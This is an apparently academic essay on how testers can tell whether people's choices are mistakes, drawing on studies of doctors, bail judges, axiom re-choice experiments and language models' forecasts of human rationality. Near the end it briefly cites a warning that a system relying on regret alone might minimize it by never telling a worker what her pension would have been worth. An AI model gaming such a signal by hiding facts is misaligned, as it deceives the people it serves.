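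Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so they can't say whether the models overrate human rationality more than people do. People do overrate it somewhat. In a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, participants predicted that other people's choices would be closer to risk-neutral than they actually were.

A later test, which included newer models, used the "beauty contest," a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to a set fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. With two-thirds, if the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0. A player who expects everyone to reason to the end will say 0 and lose to people who stopped after a step or two. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality,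 study finds* reports that the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, among others. In the words of HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models tended to lose by playing "too smart," whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists.

Language models can also make people out to be less rational than they are. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of the participants in experiments on business decisions, and on average the models appeared more rational than the people. One experiment measured how far forecasters moved their forecast toward the latest figure, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it. The ideal was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People scored 0.59 and 0.89, and GPT-4 scored 0.16 and 0.33. Because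 GPT-4 reacted less than people in both markets, it was much closer to the ideal in the stable one and much further from it in the unstable one. A tester would need to check a model's predictions about people separately for each kind of choice.

Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains by default in their own choices. Such a model could still have learned that people don't choose this way.

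### Outcomes in the emergency room

Most decisions have no textbook answer, but testers can check some of them against what happened afterward. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, did this for doctors deciding whether to test emergency patients for a heart attack. The tests are expensive, and one involves threading an instrument into the heart's arteries, but a missed heart attack can kill. The data covered 246,265 visits to one highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm on some of the patients to predict, from what the hospital knew when each patient arrived, whether a test would find a blockage that needed treatment. They then examined the doctors' decisions for the remaining patients.

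For patients whom doctors had tested, Mullainathan and Obermeyer could compare the algorithm's predictions directly with the results. Tests found a treatable blockage in about 1 percent of patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk and 55 percent of those in the highest tenth. Testing overall cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which health economists would usually consider good value, but for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk it cost $1,352,466. They estimated that 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for what is worth paying.

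Untested patients were harder to assess. Doctors had not tested many of the patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, but this showed only that the doctors and the algorithm disagreed. If the algorithm had been right, testing these patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, compared with the 266 that doctors found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible. Doctors can see how ill a patient looks, and they have the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the algorithm did not use. When the researchers added these recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

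Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death in that time is above 2 percent. Among those in the highest-risk group, the rate was 15.6 percent, and 3.3 percent died. The researchers assumed that doctors accept the 2 percent threshold, and so would not knowingly leave such patients untested, but they did not claim that it is ideal. Using this threshold comes closer to judging doctors by their own standards than using one chosen by an economist would.

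Many of these patients had not had an electrocardiogram, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. This suggests that the doctors had missed the risk, rather than recognized it and decided that the patients were too frail for treatment. The researchers also compared shifts, because doctors test more on some shifts than others and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to die in the following year.

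Finding both too many tests and too few helps to rule out an explanation based on what doctors want. A doctor who earns money from each test will test patients whose risk is too low to justify it, but she has no reason to skip patients at high risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that in their model, a doctor who estimates risk correctly can test too much but never too little, whatever she earns from testing, so a doctor who does both must be misjudging risk.

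This evidence is about groups of patients. In the highest-risk group, 84 percent had no serious heart problem within a month, so a doctor who sent home a patient from that group may have judged correctly. Similarly, a tester can't score a single verdict from the outcome of one person's choice, but can check whether the choices a model labels as mistakes turn out worse, on average, than similar choices it labels as acceptable.

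### What must be assumed about aims

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when choices and outcomes can reveal a mistake. His main example is a New York City judge who decides which defendants to release before trial, based partly on how likely they are to miss court. Researchers see what released defendants do, but not what detained defendants would have done. They also don't know how the judge weighs the harm of a missed court date against that of keeping someone in jail, or what she noticed about the defendant in the courtroom.

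If a judge predicts accurately and releases everyone whose risk is below some limit, then in any group, the average risk is below the limit for the defendants she releases and above it for those she detains. If the same limit applies to two groups, the people she releases from the first can't be riskier on average than the people she detains from the second. If they are, neither her courtroom impressions nor any limit can explain her decisions, and Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

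To apply the test to a strict judge, researchers need an upper limit on the risk of the people she detained. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so they can get one from the decisions of a more lenient judge. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants with clean records, and 10 percent of those released fail to appear. Even if everyone he detained would have failed to appear, the rate for all defendants with clean records is at most 9 + 10 = 19 percent. The strict judge releases 60 percent of such defendants, and 10 percent of those released also fail to appear, which accounts for 6 of the 19 points. At most 13 points remain for the 40 percent she detained, so their rate is at most 13/40, or about 33 percent. If 40 percent of the people she releases with a history of missed court dates fail to appear again, she has made a systematic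 mistake. She could have had fewer missed court dates, without detaining more people, by releasing more defendants with clean records and fewer with a history of missed dates.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is some limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been. Otherwise, she might have seen something in each of them that made them certain to abscond. The second is that a defendant's record matters to her only as a clue to what he will do. If she cares about it for its own sake, perhaps because she thinks people with clean records deserve a sharper lesson, she may apply a different risk threshold to each group, and the comparison is no longer informative. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic can affect what the judge wants, her decisions are consistent with accurate prediction in all but unusual cases.

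He describes three ways to justify an assumption about what the judge cares about. Researchers can follow earlier studies, appeal to legal or moral limits on what ought to matter, or report how the conclusion changes under different assumptions. Using legal limits changes what the result means, because a judge who knowingly punishes people for having a clean record breaks the rules but hasn't mispredicted anything and may feel no regret. The third approach is the most useful for testing reflective endorsement, because it shows how unusual the judge's aims would have to be for her decisions to make sense.

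Under a range of such assumptions, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They responded too little to the difference between defendants at predictably low and high risk. He also estimates how an algorithm would have done in place of these judges. Using it only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as the judges, however he weighed missed court dates against detention. Using it for all defendants did better than the judges under some weights and up to 25 percent worse under others.

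### Predicting badly and wanting something else

In both the hospital and the court, the data could show that someone had misjudged a risk. Deciding what to do about the risk required a value from outside the data, such as $150,000 for a year of life. Testing the second-lowest fifth of tested patients cost $318,603 per year of life saved. That is a mistake for someone who would pay $150,000 but not for someone who would pay $400,000, and patient outcomes cannot settle which of them is right.

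The pension case can also be divided into a probability and a preference. Suppose the worker's employer matches each dollar she pays in, and ignore taxes and investment returns. A dollar paid in is then worth $2 at seventy, if she lives that long. To compare this with a dollar now, she multiplies $2 by her chance of reaching seventy and by the weight she gives to money at that age. She thinks her chance is 30 percent, but in the records 80 percent of workers like her reach seventy.

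| Weight on money at seventy | Value of a dollar paid in, if the chance is 30 percent | Value if the chance is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60, so she cancels | $1.60, so she continues |
| 0.5 | $0.30, so she cancels | $0.80, so she still cancels |

In the first row, her mistaken forecast led her to cancel, and outcomes for people like her can show this. In the second, her forecast is just as wrong, but correcting it wouldn't change what she does. She gives money at seventy half the weight of money today, and if that is an error, survival records can't reveal it. Her forecast may also be less wrong than it looks. If nobody in her family has lived past sixty, she knows something the records leave out, just as the doctors knew what was on the electrocardiogram.

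Textbook answers divide along similar lines. The Linda puzzle is about what is probable, and a count of bank tellers would settle it. The man who finishes his evening course may be right about every fact, including how little he will enjoy the remaining classes, in which case checking the facts would not show whether finishing is a mistake. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly notes that language models do well on tasks with clearly defined goals and outcomes, whereas many human choices have no objective measure of success. A model's verdict on such a choice can contain a forecast and a claim about what the person cares about. A tester can score the forecast against what happened to similar people. To test the claim about what the worker cares about, the tester can begin by giving her the survival figures and asking whether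 she still wants to cancel.

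## Letting people choose again

A tester offers the worker an informed re-choice by giving her the survival figures and asking whether she still wants to cancel. Most experiments of this kind use small gambles instead of pensions, and participants are usually told that their choices break one of decision theory's axioms. Textbooks count every such violation as an error, and these experiments test whether the people who commit them agree.

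### Endorse, choose, revise

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a rule violation a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood both the rule and what her choices imply. Their three-stage experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

Participants began by deciding which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules concerned gambles with prizes of up to $30, but each has an everyday version:

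- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers the bus to cycling, and cycling to driving, prefers the bus to driving.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: someone who orders soup when the menu offers soup, salad and pie still prefers soup to salad when the pie runs out.
- *Consistency*: someone who picks tea over coffee picks tea again whenever the same choice comes up.
- *First-order stochastic dominance*: offered a free ticket in one of two raffles with the same prizes, someone takes the raffle with 50 tickets over the raffle with 100.
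- *Independence*: someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris also prefers a 1-in-10 chance of Rome to a 1-in-10 chance of Paris, if she gets the same thing when she loses.
- *Branch independence*: two raffles have different main prizes, but in both, one ticket in ten wins a toaster. Someone who prefers the first raffle still prefers it after both replace the toaster with a kettle.

Some people took $500,000 for certain over a gamble, then took the riskier option once both options lost the same 89 percent chance of $500,000. This pair of choices, which economists call the Allais paradox, violates the independence axiom.

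Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which colored circles stood for unknown gambles. They could let the experimenters apply the rule for them or choose for themselves. Either answer could affect what they earned, so they had a reason to endorse only rules they trusted in every case. About 85 percent endorsed each rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck added six *control rules*, each the reverse of a real one, to check whether people would endorse any rule an experimenter showed them. Under the control for transitivity, someone who prefers the bus to cycling and cycling to driving must prefer driving to the bus. Only about 10 percent of participants endorsed each control rule.

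Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the experimenters had picked because similar questions had led people to break the rules before. People who had endorsed a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the final stage, participants saw every conflict between the rules they had endorsed and the gambles they had chosen. In one example, someone chooses among a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7, and takes the chance of $10. When the $7 gamble is no longer on offer, she takes the $6 one instead. The $7 gamble is worse than the $10 one, and its presence may have made the $10 one look good. Her screen shows both choices next to the rule about irrelevant alternatives, with a neutral note that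 the rule would have led to a different choice. She can change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it is.

| What participants did | Rules they had endorsed (468 violations) | Control rules they had endorsed (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a choice to fit the rule | 218 (47%) | 25 (20%) |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 59 (13%) | 44 (35%) |
| Anything else, mostly leaving the conflict alone | 191 (41%) | 55 (44%) |

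Participants resolved 277 conflicts between their choices and the real rules. In 218 of these (79 percent), they changed the choice and kept the rule, compared with 25 of 69 (36 percent) for the control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often see their violations as mistakes.

The 79 percent leaves out the 191 violations that participants did not clearly resolve. The 218 corrected choices are 47 percent of all violations. If participants had eventually resolved every remaining case in favor of the rule, the share would have been 87 percent, so the range of possible answers is wide. Some of these participants were probably just tired, in which case leaving a conflict alone doesn't show whether they thought they had made a mistake. They left conflicts alone 31 percent of the time at the first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at the last, a difference that could be due to chance.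 But in a version of the experiment that charged $1 for choosing without the rule, and so produced more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33 to 65 percent.

### Which rules people go back to

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, checked 86 later papers and found that 55 cited this experiment as evidence that violations are mistakes. They reran the analysis and got the same totals, but objected to pooling violations across rules and participants. Dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 violations and branch independence for only 22, and a participant who broke many rules counted many times.

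The results look very different when the rules are separated:

| Rule | Violations | Changed a choice to fit it | Violations of its control rule | Changed a choice to fit the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 7 | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 42 | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 22 | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 8 | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 29 | 24% |
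| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 16 | 44% |

Bayle and colleagues calculated the share of violations each person corrected for each rule, and compared the real rules with their controls. The difference was statistically reliable only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that people treat violations of these two rules as mistakes, but that the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for the other four.

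That conclusion is less well supported for consistency. Participants corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency, as high a share as for any rule. But the control was a rule to choose differently every time, and hardly anyone endorsed it, so the comparison includes only seven violations of the control. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a larger sample. The evidence on independence is much stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that rule on 500 people online. Participants changed a choice to fit independence in 31 percent of 471 violations, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent of 216.

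Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test for irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the control rule. In the Ohio laboratory, the figures had been 71 and 17 percent. The gap between the rule and its control was 1.3 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.5 online. People in the replication again went back to this rule more readily than to its opposite, but they left most of their violations uncorrected.

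One reason for the smaller effect may be that many people online didn't follow what they were reading. The control for irrelevant alternatives was endorsed by 51 percent of people online, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. Following that rule would mean, for example, switching from soup to salad because pie was no longer available. People who accept it have probably not thought about it, and their later decisions to leave a conflict alone may not reflect much thought either.

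Misunderstanding could also explain why people return to some rules and not to others. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve gambles whose prizes are gambles, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize a violation of these rules even when someone points it out. But they also read the results on independence as a deliberate rejection of the rule. A participant who refuses to change her choices has rejected the verdict if she understood the conflict, but if she didn't, her refusal is little evidence of what she would endorse on reflection. The share of people who changed their choices doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tester also needs to check what participants understood. When Nielsen and Rehbeck did this online, people who did worse on the comprehension questions were more likely to leave a conflict unresolved than to drop the rule.

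### When breaking a rule makes sense

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the rules look too good. Ordinary rules may seem obviously right next to absurd control rules. The experiment also presented the gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances, which hid at least one reason for breaking the rules.

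Their own experiment, in Bonn, showed which prizes went together. Both gambles below depend on the same random draw:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each gamble has a 20 percent chance of paying €30. A has a 42 percent chance of paying €9 and B only 38 percent, so dominance requires choosing A. But in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and learns that B would have paid €30. If she chooses B, the most she can miss out on is €21. A person who hates to think about what she might have won can choose B while understanding that A has the better odds, much as people join the office lottery pool because they couldn't bear to watch their colleagues win without them. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles but smaller prizes, 42 percent of 90 people chose B.

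Herweg and colleagues dropped the control rules and renamed the rest "choice assistants." They also let everyone in Bonn revise everything, including choices that had not broken any rule, whereas in Ohio only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it could choose again. Reviews of choices that broke no rule can serve as *placebo re-asks*, which repeat a question without new information or any hint of error to measure how often answers change anyway. Participants also saw all their choices about one rule together, so that they could treat a pattern in their own behavior as an argument for or against the rule.

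The researchers classified each person's behavior on each of four rules by how it began and ended. They called an initial violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and following the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The 237 participants in the main experiment produced 948 cases. In 59 percent of them the person never broke the rule, and about 16 percent had no clear interpretation. Of the remaining 240, about 70 percent were intentional violations and 30 percent were mistakes.

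Much of the difference from Ohio comes from deciding whom to count. Herweg and colleagues recalculated their results using only people who had endorsed the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done:

| Rule | Intentional share of clear violations, everyone | Intentional share, only people who first endorsed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
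| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

The Ohio experiment gave people who declined a rule and then broke it no opportunity to revise their choices. This restriction excludes the people most likely to disagree with the textbook. Someone who declines a rule, breaks it and stands by her choice is the clearest case of an intentional violation.

The Bonn classification is biased in the other direction. Someone may decline a "choice assistant" only because she likes to make her own decisions, and she may even expect to follow the rule without help. If she then breaks it by accident and clicks through the last stage without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues count her violation as intentional. Changing nothing was also the easiest option, because participants had to press a button before they could alter any answer. Herweg and colleagues considered whether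 tiredness could explain their result, and point out that the participant had changed her mind about the rule in 29 percent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 percent of the mistakes. But in the other 71 percent of intentional cases, she had declined the rule at the start and still declined it at the end, as a bored participant would. For these people, a stated reason for breaking the rule would be much better evidence of intent than unchanged answers.

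Other researchers have argued with people about their particular choices instead of asking them about general rules. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people imaginary choices like those in the Allais paradox, then showed them written arguments about their choices. Few changed their answers. Humphrey and Kruse repeated this in 2024 and 2025 with many more people and modern methods, and Bayle and colleagues report that violations of independence again persisted after people read the arguments for the rule.

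These results are closer to the Ohio results than they first appear. Slovic, Tversky, Humphrey and Kruse all tested independence, the rule for which only a third of the Ohio violations led to a corrected choice. Their participants also read arguments against their own choices. Those who had broken the rule read a case for following it, and those who had followed it read a case for breaking it. People can sincerely like a rule in the abstract and dislike what it requires in a particular case, so an experiment that presents only the rule may make it look more popular than one that also gives some people a reason to break it.

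### Pressure to agree

A participant who sees that her choices conflict with a rule may guess that the experimenter wants her to change them. Control rules measure this pressure because the same experimenter presents them in the same neutral words. In Ohio, people changed a choice to fit a control rule in 20 percent of violations. They did so for the real rules in 47 percent of violations, and some of those changes may also reflect obedience or confusion.

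The few people who endorse absurd rules may be unusually eager to please, so subtracting 20 from 47 would be too simple. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore looked separately at people who had endorsed both a rule and its opposite. These people changed their choices in 40 percent of the violations of the real rules and 19 percent of the violations of the controls, so a gap of about 20 points remained.

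The online experiment gives another reason to worry about deference. Participants took a version of the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among below-average scorers, 36 percent changed their gambles to fit independence and 17 percent dropped the rule. Among above-average scorers, 27 percent changed their gambles and 30 percent dropped the rule. People who changed their gambles took 28 seconds on average to click, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that quick answers may reflect strong preferences, or that some people use rules to help with choices they find hard. One participant wrote that the gambles she had switched were the ones that had troubled her most. But the same results would appear if people who were unsure of themselves trusted the rule because an expert had written it, and then their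 agreement with a verdict would show deference to experts rather than reflection.

### Answers that change by themselves

Random changes in people's answers can look like corrections. Suppose 100 people have answered the same question twice, choosing A once and B once. An experimenter shows them both answers and invites them to choose again. Nobody thinks any harder, but each answer has a 10 percent chance of flipping at random. The chance that exactly one of a person's two answers flips, making them match, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. The experimenter would therefore record about 18 corrected mistakes. If he had also asked 100 people who had given the same answer twice, the same random flipping would have created about 18 new contradictions, and he would know not to trust the corrections.

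Nielsen and Rehbeck left out such placebo re-asks because they expected participants to get tired. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, included them. They asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary investment choices for retirement, and 237 came back for another session two to four weeks later. Each question came in several versions that differed only in presentation. For example, one version might offer a prize for winning two coin flips in a row and another a 25 percent chance of the same prize. When a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time or differently. She could then change one answer, change both or keep both. About half of the pairs they showed her already matched.

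Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0 percent of the conflicting pairs and 1.9 percent of the matching ones. Switching answers for no particular reason can't have produced much of the 46 percent unless people who contradict themselves are also much more prone to it. They probably are to some extent, since someone who finds two gambles about equally attractive is more likely both to contradict herself and to switch when asked again. A better placebo would ask people with conflicting answers to choose again without mentioning the conflict. Several experiments have let people revise earlier choices without explaining any rule, and according to Herweg and colleagues, choices in such studies have tended to become more consistent with the standard theory. Some of the improvement therefore comes from simply choosing again, and a tester should allow for this when scoring a model.

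A placebo of matching pairs also doesn't measure the wish to seem consistent. Students who wanted to impress the experimenter and students who sincerely wanted to correct their mistakes would both fix the conflicting pairs and leave the matching ones alone. Control rules can help separate the two, since someone who obeys whatever rule is on the screen will also obey an absurd one. Nielsen and Rehbeck used control rules and Herweg and colleagues used placebos, but neither study used both. An experiment that did would have a much better chance of distinguishing reflection from obedience and noise.

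The Cornell students became far more consistent. Their conflicting answers fell from 22.4 percent of the possible conflicts at the start to 8.4 percent at the end of the later session, and their violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 percent of the possible cases to 5.3 percent. Benjamin and colleagues had split independence into six simpler rules, one of which concerns the coin flips, to make each easy to understand. This may explain why their students accepted most of a principle that people in other experiments were unwilling to follow, and it suggests that some of the resistance to independence comes from difficulty understanding it.

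The students still did not accept one of the six rules after repeated opportunities. Under this rule, roughly, an outcome someone could have had but can no longer get should not affect her choice. The gambles in Bonn raise a similar issue, since the reason for choosing B is what the person would have missed. In both experiments, people may care about what might have been, and this counts as an error under a theory that treats it as irrelevant, however often they reconsider.

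### More time, plainer words, a cooler moment

A tester can let people choose again without involving rules. They can give people more time, describe the options more simply or ask again when people are in a different state, and then check whether they choose the same thing.

The second session at Cornell came several weeks after the first. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the random scatter in students' choices fell by 70 percent from the first choices to the end of the experiment. More thought made each person's answers more consistent with one another. It did not make students noticeably more cautious or more daring on average, though these estimates are imprecise. A model that assumed reflection would make people take more risk with their retirement savings would have been wrong about this group.

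Describing a choice more simply can reveal a misunderstanding without anyone having to agree to a rule. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi asked what people would pay for the same asset under two descriptions. One was $10 invested for 15 days at 6 percent interest a day, compounded daily. The other was $24 in 15 days, which is about what the investment grows to (10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 24). If someone would pay $14 for the first and $20 for the second, the $6 difference measures how far she misjudged compound interest, since the money is the same. The test doesn't depend on how patient or cautious she is, because her tastes affect both prices equally. A tester could similarly describe the worker's canceled contribution as a percentage of salary and then as monthly income after sixty-seven.

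Simplifying can also remove something that matters to the person. In an additional version of the Bonn experiment, Herweg and colleagues listed each gamble's prizes from smallest to largest, with their chances, and did not show which prizes went together. None of the 112 participants broke dominance, whereas 52 percent of participants had broken it at least once in the versions that showed which prizes went together. Even so, the list may not be the better guide to what people want, because it leaves out the fact that A might pay nothing when B would have paid €30, and a person who cares about this can't take it into account. Unlike $24 in place of a compound interest problem, the list gives less information than the description it replaces. Before treating the simpler version as the better guide, a tester has to ask whether the person agrees that nothing important is missing.

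People can also refuse a better deal after someone has explained it to them clearly. Zhang and Abaluck interviewed Americans with Medicare Part D, a public program of drug insurance mainly for older people, and walked them through the official website that finds the cheapest plan. According to Benjamin and colleagues, few wanted to switch. For some, a family member or someone else had chosen the plan. Others were satisfied with their plan and feared that a new one would be worse in some unforeseen way. The earlier example of energy customers who pay more for the same product was easier to judge because only the price differed. Insurance plans are rarely identical, and a person who can't check every difference may have good reason to pay more for the one she knows. She may also just dislike paperwork. Her stated reasons, unlike a refusal alone, help a tester judge which explanation applies.

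Asking again in a calmer moment is harder to interpret, because the person's state changes and her information may not. If the workers who ordered chocolate late in the afternoon had chosen again after lunch, more of them might have ordered fruit. That would show that hunger affected their orders, but not which order was the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck had participants say which rules they wanted to follow before making any choices. As a partial solution, a tester could ask people in advance whether the hungry choice or the full one should count. This still favors whatever state they are in when they answer, so the tester would have to ask some of them before lunch and some after.

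### Choices that someone could have improved

Even people who understand a choice may choose badly. Bernheim and Rangel's framework discards choices that people made without understanding them, so it works only if the misunderstanding can be detected. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach and two others in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Some tasks were gambles. Others looked like gambles but involved no risk, so they had an objectively best answer.

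Checking whether people had understood the tasks reliably identified some bad choices, but it missed a substantial share of those in the tasks without risk. In the gambles, it gave no evidence that misunderstanding caused the *common ratio effect*. In this violation of independence, people choose a sure prize over a larger one that is likely but not certain, yet prefer the larger prize when the chances of both shrink in the same proportion.

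The two alternatives disagreed about whether the common ratio effect is an error. One compares gambles with tasks that involve no risk, and counts a pattern as an error if it appears in both. By this standard, the effect was an error. The other treats choices as unreliable if people report low confidence in them, which suggested that the people who did *not* show the effect were in error. Neither approach held up well, because the pattern was much weaker in the tasks without risk once participants understood that there was no risk, and people often reported low confidence only because they didn't know how a gamble would turn out.

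The title uses the word "improvable." A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own aims and perfect ability to calculate would have chosen differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. Someone who spends five seconds choosing between two small gambles may lose a few cents, and it may be sensible to accept that loss to avoid having to think about the choice. A language model can do the calculation with almost no effort from the person, so it can find improvable choices nearly everywhere, but these are often not mistakes.

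### If a model labels every violation a mistake

A model that called every violation of a choice axiom a mistake would match 79 percent of the conflicts that participants resolved in Ohio, but only 47 percent of all the violations there and about 30 percent of the clear cases in Bonn. In the online replication, the average participant corrected only 21 percent of her violations of irrelevant alternatives, one of the two rules with the best support. These figures don't generalize to people at large, because the experimenters chose gambles that would provoke violations, but they do show that no single verdict fits every rule. A better model would be fairly confident that violations of transitivity and irrelevant alternatives are mistakes, at least when the person is paying attention. It would leave open whether violations of independence are mistakes, and it would look for a reason such as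 regret before calling a violation of dominance a mistake.

The model would also have to decide which choice was the mistake, and most of these rules don't settle that. In the Allais paradox, for example, the two choices conflict, but either could be the mistake. The model could instead point out the conflict, ask whether she wants to follow the rule, and let her decide what to change. It should also tell her why some people break the rule on purpose, or it will repeat the one-sided presentation that Herweg and colleagues criticized.

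Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging a good choice does more harm than missing a bad one, because an analyst can catch missed mistakes with further tests but has already discarded the flagged choices. The same applies to the training method of Horter and colleagues, in which a high bias score almost removes a preference from the data. If the model that assigns the scores treats every violation as an error, the people who choose B in Bonn will have almost no influence on what the trained chatbot learns, and the chatbot may advise everyone as if nobody minded missing out.

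Such a model would also miss every mistake that breaks no rule. The worker may have canceled because she underestimated her chance of reaching seventy, and her preferences could still satisfy all six axioms. If the pension scheme still lets her rejoin, a tester could check her decision directly by giving her the survival figures and letting her choose again. But she could choose only about future payments, because she has lost the contributions her employer would have made in the meantime. If the tester reaches her years later, he can only ask whether she wishes she had chosen otherwise.

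## Later regret and later approval

Suppose a tester finds the worker at sixty-seven and she says she wishes she had never canceled. Her regret is about as direct a sign of a mistake as he could get, but it counts as evidence only if he assumes that people's regrets reveal what they wanted all along.

### From regret to reward

People often feel and express regret when something turns out differently from what they wanted. Armstrong has proposed a normative assumption that these feelings and words carry true information about a person's reward. Under this assumption, an expression of regret makes one planner-reward pair more likely than another that predicts the same behavior. Armstrong regards such an assumption as part of the definition of what a person wants, because no observation could prove it right or wrong.

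He illustrates the proposal with a gift. Chance gives someone either a sword or an iPhone, and she then says either that she is happy with it or that she is unhappy. Suppose she would say "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. Her reward has four parts, each of which can be negative:

- α is how much more she wants the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy," whatever the gift.
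- γ is how much more she likes saying it if she got the sword.
- δ is how much more she likes saying it if she got the iPhone.

After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more to her than saying "unhappy," so a fully rational person says it if β + γ ≥ 0. After the iPhone, the difference is β + δ, and she says "unhappy" if β + δ ≤ 0. Together these conditions give γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. A fully anti-rational person, who always takes the worse option, would say the same things if γ ≤ −β ≤ δ. Neither condition mentions α, because she has no influence over which gift she gets. Her words therefore fit four quite different people:

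| The gift she wants | What she wants to say | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | The truth | Rational | She tells the truth |
| Sword | A lie | Anti-rational | She tries to lie and tells the truth |
| iPhone | A lie | Rational | She lies successfully |
| iPhone | The truth | Anti-rational | She tries to tell the truth and lies |

If we assume that expressed regret is true, α can't be negative. This rules out the two cases where she wants the iPhone, so she must prefer the sword. But we still can't tell whether she is rational, because she might be a bad liar who wanted to hide her preference.

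Observing more of her behavior can help. Suppose she can change her chances of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and then says she is happy with it, she looks rational, but if she tries to avoid it and then says she is happy with it, she looks anti-rational. She could also be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about talking, or the reverse, but those planners take longer to describe. A preference for simple explanations, which did not help without the assumption about regret, now favors the planner that treats both decisions alike, especially if she behaves consistently over many such gifts.

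People don't always mean what they say about their gifts. Someone who has just received a sword from a beloved but formal great-aunt will say he is delighted. He may speak differently in private, or he may be complaining about another gift. The observer then needs a list of the situations in which regret is sincere, and a long list of exceptions removes the advantage of simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. Asking people requires the further assumption that they answer correctly.

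He also warns against relying on regret alone, since a system that did so might simply minimize it, for example by never telling the worker what her pension would have been worth. Regrets collected from interviews, diaries or later conversations with a chatbot may also be insincere. If the worker says at a colleague's retirement party that she was a fool to cancel, she may mean it, or she may be complimenting her colleague.

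### The same loan on two dates

Whether someone sincerely regrets a decision can depend on when they are asked. In an example from an online discussion, a man lends a large sum to Jim, who promises to repay it in exactly a year and gives him no reason for doubt. Two months later, Jim vanishes. When the year ends without repayment, the lender regrets the loan. A month after that, Jim reappears, apologizes for the delay and pays back double, and the lender is glad he made the loan.

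Suppose a model had called the loan a mistake. A tester who asked the lender after twelve months would mark the verdict right, and one who asked after thirteen would mark it wrong, even though the lender knew the same things when he made the loan. Another participant in the discussion objected that a drunk driver who gets home safely wouldn't endorse having driven drunk. That is true of many drivers, but they have to set aside the outcome to judge this way, which people find hard.

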